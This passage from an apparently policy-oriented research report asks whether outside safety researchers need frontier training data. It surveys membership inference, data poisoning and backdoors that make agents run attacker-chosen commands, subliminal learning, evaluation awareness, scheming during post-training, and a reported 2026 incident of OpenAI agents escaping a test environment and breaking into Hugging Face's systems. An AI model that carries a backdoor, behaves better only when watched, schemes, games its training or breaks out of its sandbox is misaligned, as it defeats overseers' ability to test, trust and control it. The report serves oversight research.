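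The team could find this out only because OLMo 2's corpus is public. They searched it to confirm that the "unseen" texts were not in it, and matched those texts with training texts similar in wording and, where possible, in age and quality. Nobody outside the company can run these checks on a closed model, so the error rates for that model stay unknown.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that better methods would not solve this. To show that a developer used a text, an accuser has to know how often a model that had never seen the text would score it just as highly. That requires training such models, which an outsider can't do. An outsider can instead compare the text with others that the model has not seen, but any difference between the texts can distort the result.

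In the paper's best example, J.K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random from a list and could just as well have called him Leo Osborne. A developer trains a model on the web but leaves out the novels. The model will still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version of the text than to the Leo Osborne version, because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. A membership test that compares the two versions would therefore wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the novels.

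Zhang and colleagues accept extraction of long passages as sound evidence, since a model is very unlikely to produce one by chance. They also accept tests that rely on random content added to a text before it is published. For example, a publisher could add a random nine-digit number to an article and later rank all possible nine-digit numbers by how well the model predicts them. If the model never saw the article, the real number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so treating a place in the top 1% as evidence of training has a false positive rate of at most 1%. Watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the wording, work in a similar way. Developers of a new safety test could add either one, but neither method helps with text that is already online without such a marker.

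The matched comparison that Cooper and colleagues proposed in 2026 lets researchers choose the false positive rate. That rate holds only if the comparison texts were selected in the same way as the suspect text and, apart from whether the model was trained on them, don't differ from it in any way that affects the score. Zhang and colleagues say outsiders can't check this assumption for a closed model, and Cooper and colleagues themselves describe the guarantee as only as good as the match. The objection matters a lot for a text that scores slightly higher than expected, but hardly at all for a whole chapter of Harry Potter.

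### Has the model already seen the test?

Benchmark contamination should be easier to detect, because a benchmark contains many questions and weak evidence from each can add up. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only ordinary access to a model's answers. At 16 positions in each document, the model predicts the next token twice, once from the preceding text alone and once with extracts from three similar documents placed in front. The extracts tend to improve the predictions if the model has not seen the document and worsen them if it has memorized it. The method counts how often each change occurs. An audit of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 queries.

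On 11 open models with known training data, the method distinguished datasets a model had seen from those it had not, with a mean AUC of 0.952. Three earlier methods that also use only the model's answers scored between 0.56 and 0.73. For single documents, the new method's AUC was about 0.74. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that some of this success may come from the difference in dates, because all the unseen datasets were newer than the training data.

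The method did much worse on five frontier models: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-k2.6. The two Claude models mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, which made the audit unreliable. On the other three, datasets the team expected the models to have seen scored close to new material from 2026. MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark from 2021, scored no higher than the new material on any of the five models. This is more likely due to a weakness in the method than to the absence of MMLU from the training data.

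Lau and colleagues attribute the weak results to the models' ability. A strong model predicts most of a familiar kind of text correctly with or without help, so few predictions change and the score depends on only a few positions. The method will therefore become less sensitive as models improve. It also requires the auditor to write the beginning of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow with newer models.

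### What the weights add

Outsiders can do somewhat better with the weights and a few confirmed examples of training data. *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (Zhu, Tang et al., 2026) compares the gradient of each suspect example with the gradients of examples known to be in the training data. After training, the gradients of training examples tend to point in similar directions, while those of unseen examples are noisier.

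The team tested their method, GradAudit, on six models that handle both images and text, the largest with 8.2 billion parameters. The AUC was between 0.637 and 0.872 for pretraining data and between 0.801 and 0.927 for fine-tuning data, which came last in training and left less time for forgetting. With the threshold set to flag 5% of unseen examples by mistake, GradAudit caught between 13.5% and 66.8% of the training examples. It doesn't need the whole corpus, but it needs reference examples, and for a closed model only the developer can confirm which examples were in the training data.

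Zhu and colleagues then took 810 captioned frames from Studio Ghibli films and estimated what share of them three models had trained on. GradAudit's estimates were roughly three times those of other methods. The team had no frames they knew were outside the training data, so they used frames paired with the wrong captions instead. Without the corpora, nobody can tell which estimates are more accurate.

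### A million documents

Even a much better membership test would produce too many false alarms at scale. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of a million private documents a developer trained on, and has a test with a false positive rate of 1%. If none of the documents were in the corpus, the test would still produce 10,000 false alarms. If 1,000 of them were in the corpus and the test caught half, it would flag 500 documents correctly and 9,990 by mistake, so fewer than one in 20 of the flagged documents would be in the corpus.

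The researcher might still hope to estimate the total by allowing for the false alarms:

Share in the corpus = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In the second case, this gives (1.049% − 1%) / (50% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is correct. But if the researcher thought the false positive rate was 0.9%, the same results would give 0.3%, three times the real figure. No outsider knows the false positive rate for a closed model that precisely.

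A researcher with the corpus can look the documents up. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) built a search tool that works like OLMoTrace and tested it on 360 passages from three open corpora. It found every passage and returned the original document for 357 of them. The other three each appeared in more than ten documents. This kind of search can miss paraphrases, but a long exact match is not a false positive.

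### Ordinary use and deliberate extraction

Barmina and colleagues built the tool to find out how often models reproduce training text when nobody is trying to make them. They collected 200,000 outputs from three open-corpus models (Comma, a version of Comma with further training on mostly Danish text, and Olmo 3 32B) and checked each output against the corresponding corpus. The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the corpus, with ranges covering the models and corpora.

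| What the model received | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

Models copied far less when prompted with ordinary sentences than under deliberate extraction. With no prompt, they often copied as much as under deliberate extraction, and Olmo 3 copied considerably more. Much of the unprompted copying was of harmless text that occurs many times in the corpus, such as software licences and code. But 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs contained a long passage that occurs only once in its corpus, compared with 5.1% under deliberate extraction.

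In tests, a model given the start of a training document continued that document in only 1.0% to 2.2% of cases. Most of the long matches came from other documents, so a researcher who had only the original document to compare with would have missed them.

These results apply to models without post-training, and the prompts were not real user requests, so the rates for a commercial chatbot could be quite different. Barmina and colleagues could not have run the study on a closed model. The nearest substitute is comparing a chatbot's answers with a snapshot of the web, as Aerni and colleagues did in 2025. This comparison can find text copied from public pages, but not from licensed archives or users' conversations.

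Outsiders can test whether a model has memorized a text if they have a copy and already suspect that the model has seen it. They get a firm answer only if the model reproduces a long passage. They can't measure how much of the corpus the model has memorized, because that takes a random sample of the corpus. They also can't find a memorized private letter that nobody thought to test for. The model might print the letter unprompted, but outsiders couldn't tell it from an invented one.

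A researcher would not need a copy of the corpus to fill these gaps. The developer could take a random sample of documents by a rule that the researcher sets, run the 50-token test on each, and report the results. It could do the same for every document that contains a phone number or a question from a safety benchmark. Ahmed and colleagues note that the 50-token test is already standard in release reports for frontier models, and cite those for Gemini and Llama. The developer would also have to report the worst cases, because an average rate can hide them. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *1984* even though its average rate was 0.6%. The computing needed to search the corpus is affordable. Barmina and colleagues used 52 terabytes of storage and 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time to index the roughly six trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining data.

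## Can poisoned or dangerous data be found without the corpus?

Attackers can poison a training corpus because most pretraining data comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Planted material can create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and then does what the attacker planned. Outsiders can test for memorization if they have a copy of the text they suspect, but they usually don't know a backdoor's trigger or the behaviour it sets off.

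### How much poison does it take?

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 were enough to implant a backdoor. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They chose a harmless backdoor whose trigger only made the model produce gibberish.

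With 250 documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. If the same number were enough for a corpus of ten trillion tokens, only about four tokens in every 100 million would be poisoned.

Nobody has shown that the result extends that far. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that 13 billion parameters is small by frontier standards. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, though in a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened it.

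*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour. The researchers pretrained models with up to four billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, some of them poisoned, then post-trained the models on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a user's computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the command.

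When 0.1% of the corpus was poisoned, or roughly half a million documents, the largest agent issued the command on 92.7% of prompts if the trigger was ordinary text that a user might well type, and on 10.5% if it was a rare string of characters. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Getting a model to take a harmful action therefore seems to require far more poisoned data than getting it to produce gibberish, though the attack was more effective on larger models in every comparison.

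In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend with model size. They planted opinions that favoured one company over its rival, then trained the models to follow instructions. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the planted bias. The two largest, with 709 million and 1.3 billion, kept less than 15%.

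Researchers also disagree about whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In tests on fine-tuning, *SilentCall* (2026) found, like Souly and colleagues, that a backdoor's success depends on the number. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied a subtler poison that changes a model's opinions through innocent-looking answers, and found that its success depends on the share. In those tests, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. There is good evidence for a near-constant number with simple triggers, but someone searching a corpus can't assume that it will contain about 250 poisoned documents.

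### Why tests of the finished model can miss a trigger

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to guess it. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the trigger is three tokens long. There are then 10¹⁵ possible triggers, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 32,000 years. The tester would also have to recognise the bad behaviour. Gibberish is obvious, but a slanted answer or a small flaw in code may not be.

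Ordinary tests do not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. The finished agents never issued the attacker's command in response to a standard set of harmless requests. Draganov and colleagues questioned their poisoned models directly and asked a second model to judge whether anything seemed wrong. The judge flagged a problem in every test of models that always expressed the planted opinion, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. It did much worse when the opinion depended on a trigger.

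Outsiders can do better than guess, at least if they have the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. The scanner relies on memorization. A poisoned model may have memorized the poisoned data, so the trigger may appear in text it generates without a prompt.

This may fail if the trigger is a topic instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a model whose trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and only one of 512 free outputs was related to it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to read part of a trigger from a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. But an attacker who prepared for the method could defeat it in all 16 models tested.

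### Looking for a few hundred documents among billions

The search is hard even with the corpus. The Olmo 3 team had 9.7 billion web documents left after filtering and deduplication. If 250 of those were poisoned, that would be about one in 39 million. A researcher who read a million documents at random would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

Software can read every document, but it makes mistakes. Suppose about 250 documents in a corpus of 9.7 billion are poisoned, and a very good classifier catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 248 poisoned documents and 9.7 million clean ones. A developer who just wants a safe model can delete everything flagged and lose only 0.1% of the data, but a researcher who wants to know whether anyone attacked the corpus would have to pick out the 248 poisoned documents from the millions of clean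 ones.

Attackers can also make up for a filter by planting more poisoned documents. In the gibberish experiments 100 documents were too few, so a filter that caught 60% of 250 might have been enough to stop the attack. To leave only 100, it would have had to catch 96% of 2,500 or 99.6% of 25,000. Hu and colleagues say filters need near-perfect recall, meaning they must catch almost every poisoned document. The most effective poison in their study read like ordinary technical writing, which left little for a filter to detect.

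Anomaly detection, which looks for documents that differ from the rest, has done badly even on small datasets. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters on 5,040 ordinary examples mixed with 100 poisoned ones. Most filters caught none of the poisoned examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means catching every poisoned example with no false alarms.

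Looking for groups of documents may work better than checking them one at a time. Each poisoned document can look normal, but the model has to learn the same thing from all of them, so they need something in common. *TraceGuard* (2026) uses such shared patterns to filter sets of captioned images, and it suppressed various attacks across 19 test configurations. It also removed some data from sets that contained no poison, and attackers who adapt to the method remain a problem.

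Deduplication removes poison only if the attacker repeats the same document. Graf and colleagues simulated comments planted on web pages and ran the pages through the public Olmo 3 filters. They estimated that about 0.13% of attempts would end up in the training data, so an attacker would need to target roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in. Adding a deduplication step did not change that estimate.

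Records of where and when each document was collected may be more useful. Graf and colleagues suggest separating readers' comments from the main text of a page, flagging pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing snapshots of the same page to see what was added. A researcher could do this only if the developer had kept the web addresses and crawl dates, so a right of access would need to cover these records as well as the text.

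The corpus is most useful once someone already suspects a problem. If a tip or a scan of the weights revealed a strange phrase, an index like OLMoTrace's could find every document containing it within seconds. The documents' sources and dates could then show whether the phrase came from one website over a few weeks or from thousands of unrelated pages. The developer could run this search and report the results without handing over the corpus. But finding nothing wouldn't rule out poisoning, because Hu and colleagues cite an attack whose trigger doesn't have to appear in the training data.

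### The LAION-5B audit

Searching training data has worked well for dangerous material that somebody has already catalogued. LAION-5B is a public dataset of more than five billion links to web images, each paired with text. Developers used it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported that the dataset included images of child sexual abuse.

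Thiel, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, did not need approval from LAION or any model developer for the audit. US law bars most institutions, including his, from viewing such images, even to check what they are. Researchers use perceptual hashing instead, according to an article copied in the AI Incident Database. Software reduces each image to a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images.

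The team identified more than 1,000 child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B after examining only part of the dataset. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reported that the full number was probably thousands higher. LAION took its datasets offline. According to 404 Media, LAION's leaders had long before discussed in public chats the possibility that the data contained such images, but it took outside researchers to confirm this and start counting them.

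Removing the datasets did not affect copies people had already downloaded or models they had already trained. Fortune (2023) reported that the Observatory told anyone who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or have them cleaned. The Observatory also wanted platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion for download.

Outsiders would have struggled to learn this from the image generators alone. A model that produces an abusive image may have trained on similar ones, or may have combined innocent pictures of children with adult pornography. The audit is therefore a strong example of research that needed the data, though nobody had to read it. A frontier developer could run the same fingerprint search on a private corpus and report the number of matches, but researchers would need some assurance that the search had covered all of it. Fingerprints can't find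 images that haven't been catalogued, and there is no similar catalogue of poisoned documents.

### Was the dangerous text really removed?

Developers can also filter out material that is dangerous in itself, such as detailed text on biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about hazardous biology from the pretraining data and found that the resulting open-weight models resisted attempts to put the knowledge back. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

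Filtering data differs from teaching a model to refuse. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* that refusal training and "unlearning" suppress a capability without removing it, and that other researchers have repeatedly recovered suppressed capabilities with cheap fine-tuning. They describe data filtering as one of the few interventions shown to withstand such tampering.

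An outsider could use this difference to check a developer's claim by fine-tuning the model on a small amount of related text and measuring how fast its knowledge improves. Asking the model about dangerous biology wouldn't be enough, since it can give the same reply whether the knowledge is missing or hidden. A sudden jump after fine-tuning would suggest that the knowledge was already there. Slow improvement would fit with filtering, though it wouldn't prove that the filter had caught everything, and a very capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. The outsider would need permission to fine-tune the model but wouldn't need access to the corpus.

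Checking the filter itself does require the corpus, and a random sample would be too weak. If a researcher read 10,000 documents and found nothing dangerous, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of all documents were dangerous. In a corpus of 9.7 billion, that would still allow for 2.9 million. Three other checks would tell them more:

- The researcher could draw up a list of known hazardous papers and have the developer search for them. The developer shouldn't see the list until the corpus is final, or it could remove just those papers.
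- An independent classifier could scan the whole corpus, including the documents that the developer rejected. That would show what the filter missed and what it removed unnecessarily.
- Before filtering starts, the researcher could add marked test documents to the raw data, some of them reworded, and count how many get through. This would measure the filter's recall directly, but it has to happen before training.

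None of these would help if the developer showed the researcher a clean corpus and trained on a different one. The developer would have to record a fingerprint of each batch of data as the model trained on it, so that the researcher could later confirm that the corpus they were shown matched the training data. A law that granted access only after a model's release would come too late for the marked documents, and possibly for the fingerprints too.

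### When the data looks innocent

All these searches assume that a person or program can recognise dangerous data on seeing it. The strongest evidence against that assumption is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. They found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to that trait.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as pandas, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only answers that were just numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of them. In many cases, when asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's more frequently than did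 a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction.

The effect could be large. When the team used politicians instead of animals, one model mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Yet a simple classifier was barely better than guessing at distinguishing the panda-lover's numbers from the control numbers, with an AUC of 0.53. A better classifier might find a difference, but a person reading the dataset would see only numbers.

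There are good reasons to treat this evidence with caution. One of the three models that van der Weijden and colleagues tested showed almost no effect, and some animals became less popular after training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the model's own weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also usually faded when the instructions at the top of the conversation differed from those used in training. In one setting, a student model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the original instructions and in 12.9% with no instructions, not far above the 8.9% for a model without this training.

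Draganov and colleagues developed a version that is harder to dismiss. Their poison consisted of ordinary questions with short, sensible answers, and it worked even when the teacher and student were different models. Filters that caught every example of some cruder kinds of poison caught less than 6% of this poison, even when the team told the filtering model exactly how the attack worked. But in most of their tests every example in the dataset was poisoned, which is very different from a few hundred poisoned documents in a web crawl. Like the studies of number lists, theirs used fine-tuning data, so it is unclear whether anything similar happens in pretraining.

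Data attribution can sometimes find what a person reading the data would miss. Weckbecker and colleagues used EK-FAC, an influence-function method, to score each number list and the individual tokens in it. When they masked the highest-scoring tokens during training, the effect usually shrank. Removing whole lists worked for some models and animals but not for others, and they couldn't explain the difference. Another method, which compares teachers with different favourite animals, usually did better, but someone investigating a real attack probably wouldn't have matching teachers to compare.

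Testing the model that wrote the data may be more practical. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a preference for dolphins passed from one model to another through faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, about as strongly even when the text contradicted it. The paper suggests tracking which model generated each piece of data and checking that model for bad traits. This matters for frontier models because their developers use a lot of synthetic data, and OpenAI, for example, does not name all the models that generated it. A researcher who could read all of that data might find nothing wrong with it, and would still need to know which models wrote it and be able to test them.

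## Would open models or deeper model access do instead?

Most of the research on attribution, memorization and poisoning used models whose training data was already public, or models the researchers trained themselves. Safety researchers might therefore manage without full access to frontier training data. They could study models with public training data, ask for deeper access to the frontier models, or ask only for the data from the last stages of training.

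### What open-corpus models have made possible

Olmo 3 is probably the most useful stand-in for a frontier model. Ettinger and colleagues released its pretraining dataset (Dolma 3), the larger pool of text they drew it from, the post-training data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints. They trained the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for about $2.75 million at market prices, so a well-funded group could repeat the whole run with altered data.

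The two Comma models, with seven billion parameters each, were trained on a less contentious corpus. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes this corpus of eight terabytes of public domain or openly licensed text. The models did about as well as others trained on the same amount of unlicensed text.

Open post-training data has already helped with a safety problem. In September 2026, Ai2 (the Allen Institute) described a study by the research company Goodfire. Preference training had made Ai2's Olmo model more capable, but also more willing to answer harmful requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals. Goodfire traced part of the change to examples in which the preferred response went along with a harmful request and the rejected response discouraged it. It could then alter those examples and test the effect.

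They also found a change that nobody would have thought to test for. Preference training had made Olmo more willing to write stories in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. This change is harmless, but a dangerous one could also go unnoticed, and a researcher who can only send queries to the developer might never ask about it.

Some experiments are easier with an open corpus than with a frontier one. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five small models in November 2026, with all their training data and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on a single machine with eight GPUs, and the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines. A university team could train the smallest model dozens of times, changing the data each time. Nobody outside a few companies could afford to do that with a frontier corpus, even if the law gave them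 a copy.

### How far they trail the frontier

By a common rule of thumb, a training run takes about six calculations per parameter per token. For the larger Olmo 3 model, that is 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ calculations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, more than 450 times as many.

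NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra is closer to frontier scale than Olmo 3. It has 550 billion parameters, uses 55 billion of them for each token, and was pretrained on about 20 trillion tokens. By the same rule, that is about six times the computing used for Olmo 3 and about a seventy-fifth of that used for Grok 4. NVIDIA also published the reward model it used in post-training. But it released only "major portions" of the pretraining corpus, so a researcher who can't find a text in the published part can't conclude that it was missing from the full corpus.

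Open models are also much less capable than frontier models. In October, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combined nine tests into a single index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 58. The best models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, and neither comes with its training corpus. Ettinger and colleagues call Olmo 3.1 Think the best open-corpus model of its size, but it is probably further behind, since it roughly matches Qwen 3 32B, a model from early 2025. On a set of scientific research tasks in the index, the leading model passed 63%, while most of the open-weight models passed fewer than 10%.

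This matters for safety because only capable models can carry out some of the most worrying behaviours. A model that can't finish a long task won't show how it would cheat on one, and a model that rarely notices it is being tested is a poor guide to how a model that usually notices will behave.

### Which findings carry over

General ability scales fairly predictably within a family of models. Ai2 fitted a trend line to the scores of the four smaller Olmicro models, and the line predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. But the largest model is only about twice the size of the next one, and all five had the same design and training recipe. Predicting a frontier model's score from these models would require extrapolating much further.

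Safety findings have been less consistent. Larger models were about as easy as smaller ones to poison with a simple backdoor, easier to poison with harmful commands, and harder to poison with opinions. Attribution results carried over between training runs for broad kinds of data but not for individual documents.

Open-corpus models therefore seem good for finding out how something works, such as which kinds of data weaken a safeguard. They are less reliable for estimating how strong the effect will be in a frontier model. A few studies that repeated open-model experiments with a frontier developer's data would show which results researchers can trust without further access.

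Researchers can't answer questions about a particular company's model by studying an open corpus. They would learn little from Dolma 3, for example, about whether OpenAI's filters missed something or whether one of Anthropic's reward signals encouraged deception.

### Deeper access to the model

Another option is to leave the training data with the developer and let outsiders examine the model's internals. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argues for this in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). Its main concern is evaluation awareness, where a model behaves better because it recognises that it is being tested.

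Researchers experimented with editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages speculating that the model was being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An outsider with ordinary access can't make these edits. Reading the reasoning isn't enough either, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words.

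Apollo Research, which specialises in AI deception, wants evaluators to have, at a minimum, the model's raw reasoning, its internal activity, permission to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. This list does not include training data, so Apollo puts access to the model first for testing whether a finished model is deceiving its testers.

The most direct evidence that training data might help comes from an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025, in which four teams tried to discover an objective hidden in a model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites the game as evidence for deeper access, because every team that succeeded had both the weights and the training data, and the team limited to the model's public interface failed.

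This comparison can't separate the value of the data from the value of the weights, because the successful teams had both and the unsuccessful team had neither. A better test would add one team with only the weights and another with the data and the public interface. The experimenters also planted the objective, which probably left clearer traces in the training data than an objective that emerges by accident would.

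### Can one kind of access replace another?

Goyal and colleagues studied a related question more systematically by training small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied each probe's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the target model it could access.

The first audit measured fairness, using a probe to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how differently a small classifier treated two groups of people. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because this kind of unfairness is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to measure it.

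The second audit tested whether the probe could detect a developer cheating by reporting a classifier's response to a different input instead of its real response to the query. With only the final prediction, the probe's AUC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries. Access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05.

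The third audit tested how well probes could detect lies by four language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer, the one nearest the output, raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of example transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 for probes without hidden-layer access, but only about 0.06 for probes with it. On average, more examples only partly made up for less access, since probes reached an AUC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and a hidden layer, they reached 0.98.

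Goyal and colleagues use "data" to mean queries to the model and its responses. They did not give any probe access to a training corpus, though they suggest that a later study could. Their finding that resources can partly replace one another therefore doesn't show that a researcher with enough model access could do without the corpus, or the reverse.

The lie detectors also generalised poorly to other kinds of lie. With the most examples and full access, they averaged an AUC of 0.99 on the kind they had trained on and 0.67 on others. More access sometimes made this worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to one kind of lie. An auditor of a frontier model would often be looking for a kind of deception that nobody has labelled examples of. Records of how the model was trained might help more in that case.

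### Asking only for the last stages of training

In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo Research proposes that outsiders examine a model's post-training as well as the finished model. Apollo is concerned about scheming, where a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Tests of the finished model could miss scheming if the model is good at choosing when to misbehave and people can't follow its reasoning. The signs may be easier to see partway through training.

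Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, explains why in a longer version of the essay. Early in reinforcement learning, a model that has just discovered how to game its training will probably have to write out its reasoning, but with practice it may no longer need to. Training also penalises clumsy misbehaviour, which could make a model scheme more cautiously. Meinke thinks there is a somewhat over 50% chance that scheming would be detectable during post-training and much harder to detect afterwards. He thinks scheming is unlikely to arise in pretraining, so the trillions of tokens of web text would be mostly irrelevant.

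The proposal has three tiers:

- **Checkpoint evaluations** test versions of the model saved during training. The developer could run the tests and return the results, or let the outsider question the checkpoints directly. The outsider sees no training data.
- **Data inspections** cover the example answers, the reinforcement-learning tasks and reward signals, and the rollouts. They can show whether the model schemed on tasks it really trained on and got rewarded for it. They can also help establish whether the cause was one bad dataset, which is fairly easy to fix, or a pressure that runs through hundreds of tasks.
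- **Process reviews** cover what the developer did when something went wrong. A developer who sees alarming reasoning might add examples with nicer-looking reasoning. This could be sensible once, but if the developer does it many times, the model may learn to hide its reasoning instead of changing its aims.

Apollo Research gives three reasons for involving outsiders. Developers mostly study training to fix problems with a model's usefulness, and have less incentive to look for hidden scheming. If they look and find nothing, they can't publish the confidential records that would convince anyone else. And an outside group could build expertise across several companies. Apollo also expects little delay to releases, because the work can go on while the model trains. Apollo intends to offer these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the outcome.

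### How strong is the case for these assessments?

Nobody has yet shown that a schemer would be visible during training and hidden by the end. The essay acknowledges that schemers have not been seen to emerge outside experiments, which makes it hard to know how to test for them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a digest of policy news, reports one result from Apollo's own work on checkpoints of o3. In a scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with its grader over the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. Checkpoints can therefore reveal a trend, but this behaviour was more common in the later checkpoint, so it is not an example of something a test near the end of training would have missed.

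An incident in 2026 provides better evidence that outsiders need the training records. OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to MINT Research, OpenAI later reported that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced it. Three outside researchers investigated the break-in, but the scope they agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. They would have needed the rollouts and rewards to settle that question, because testing the finished model would not have been enough, however deep their access.

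Apollo's essay argues that outsiders would add little on problems such as reward hacking that gets in the way of useful training, because developers already work hard on those. In a reply, Jongwon Park disagrees, writing that a single internal team shares its own blind spots and that companies with strong security teams still bring in outsiders to test their defences. Alex Mallen, another commenter whom MINT Research quotes, finds it more plausible that a model would begin to scheme while it is in use than during training. If he is right, the training records might contain no sign of it. Meinke doubts that such a schemer could be both consistent and hard to catch, since it would have had no practice at judging when it was being watched.

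OpenAI defends a lighter kind of review in *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For one set of large worst-case experiments, it asked outsiders to check its methods and evidence instead of running the tests themselves, because few organisations outside the major labs have the equipment and skills to run them. The reviewers found gaps, which OpenAI says it addressed. This may well be the practical choice for very expensive experiments, but reviewers who start from the developer's evidence are less likely to find something the developer never looked for.

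Data inspections could help with problems besides scheming. Meinke describes a developer that secretly trains its model to serve a particular customer or politician, or to underperform on certain tasks unless the prompt contains a password. Testers would have to guess the trigger, but it would probably appear in the training data. As with a filtered corpus, the inspector would need a way to confirm that the records were complete.

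### Where open data is the weakest substitute

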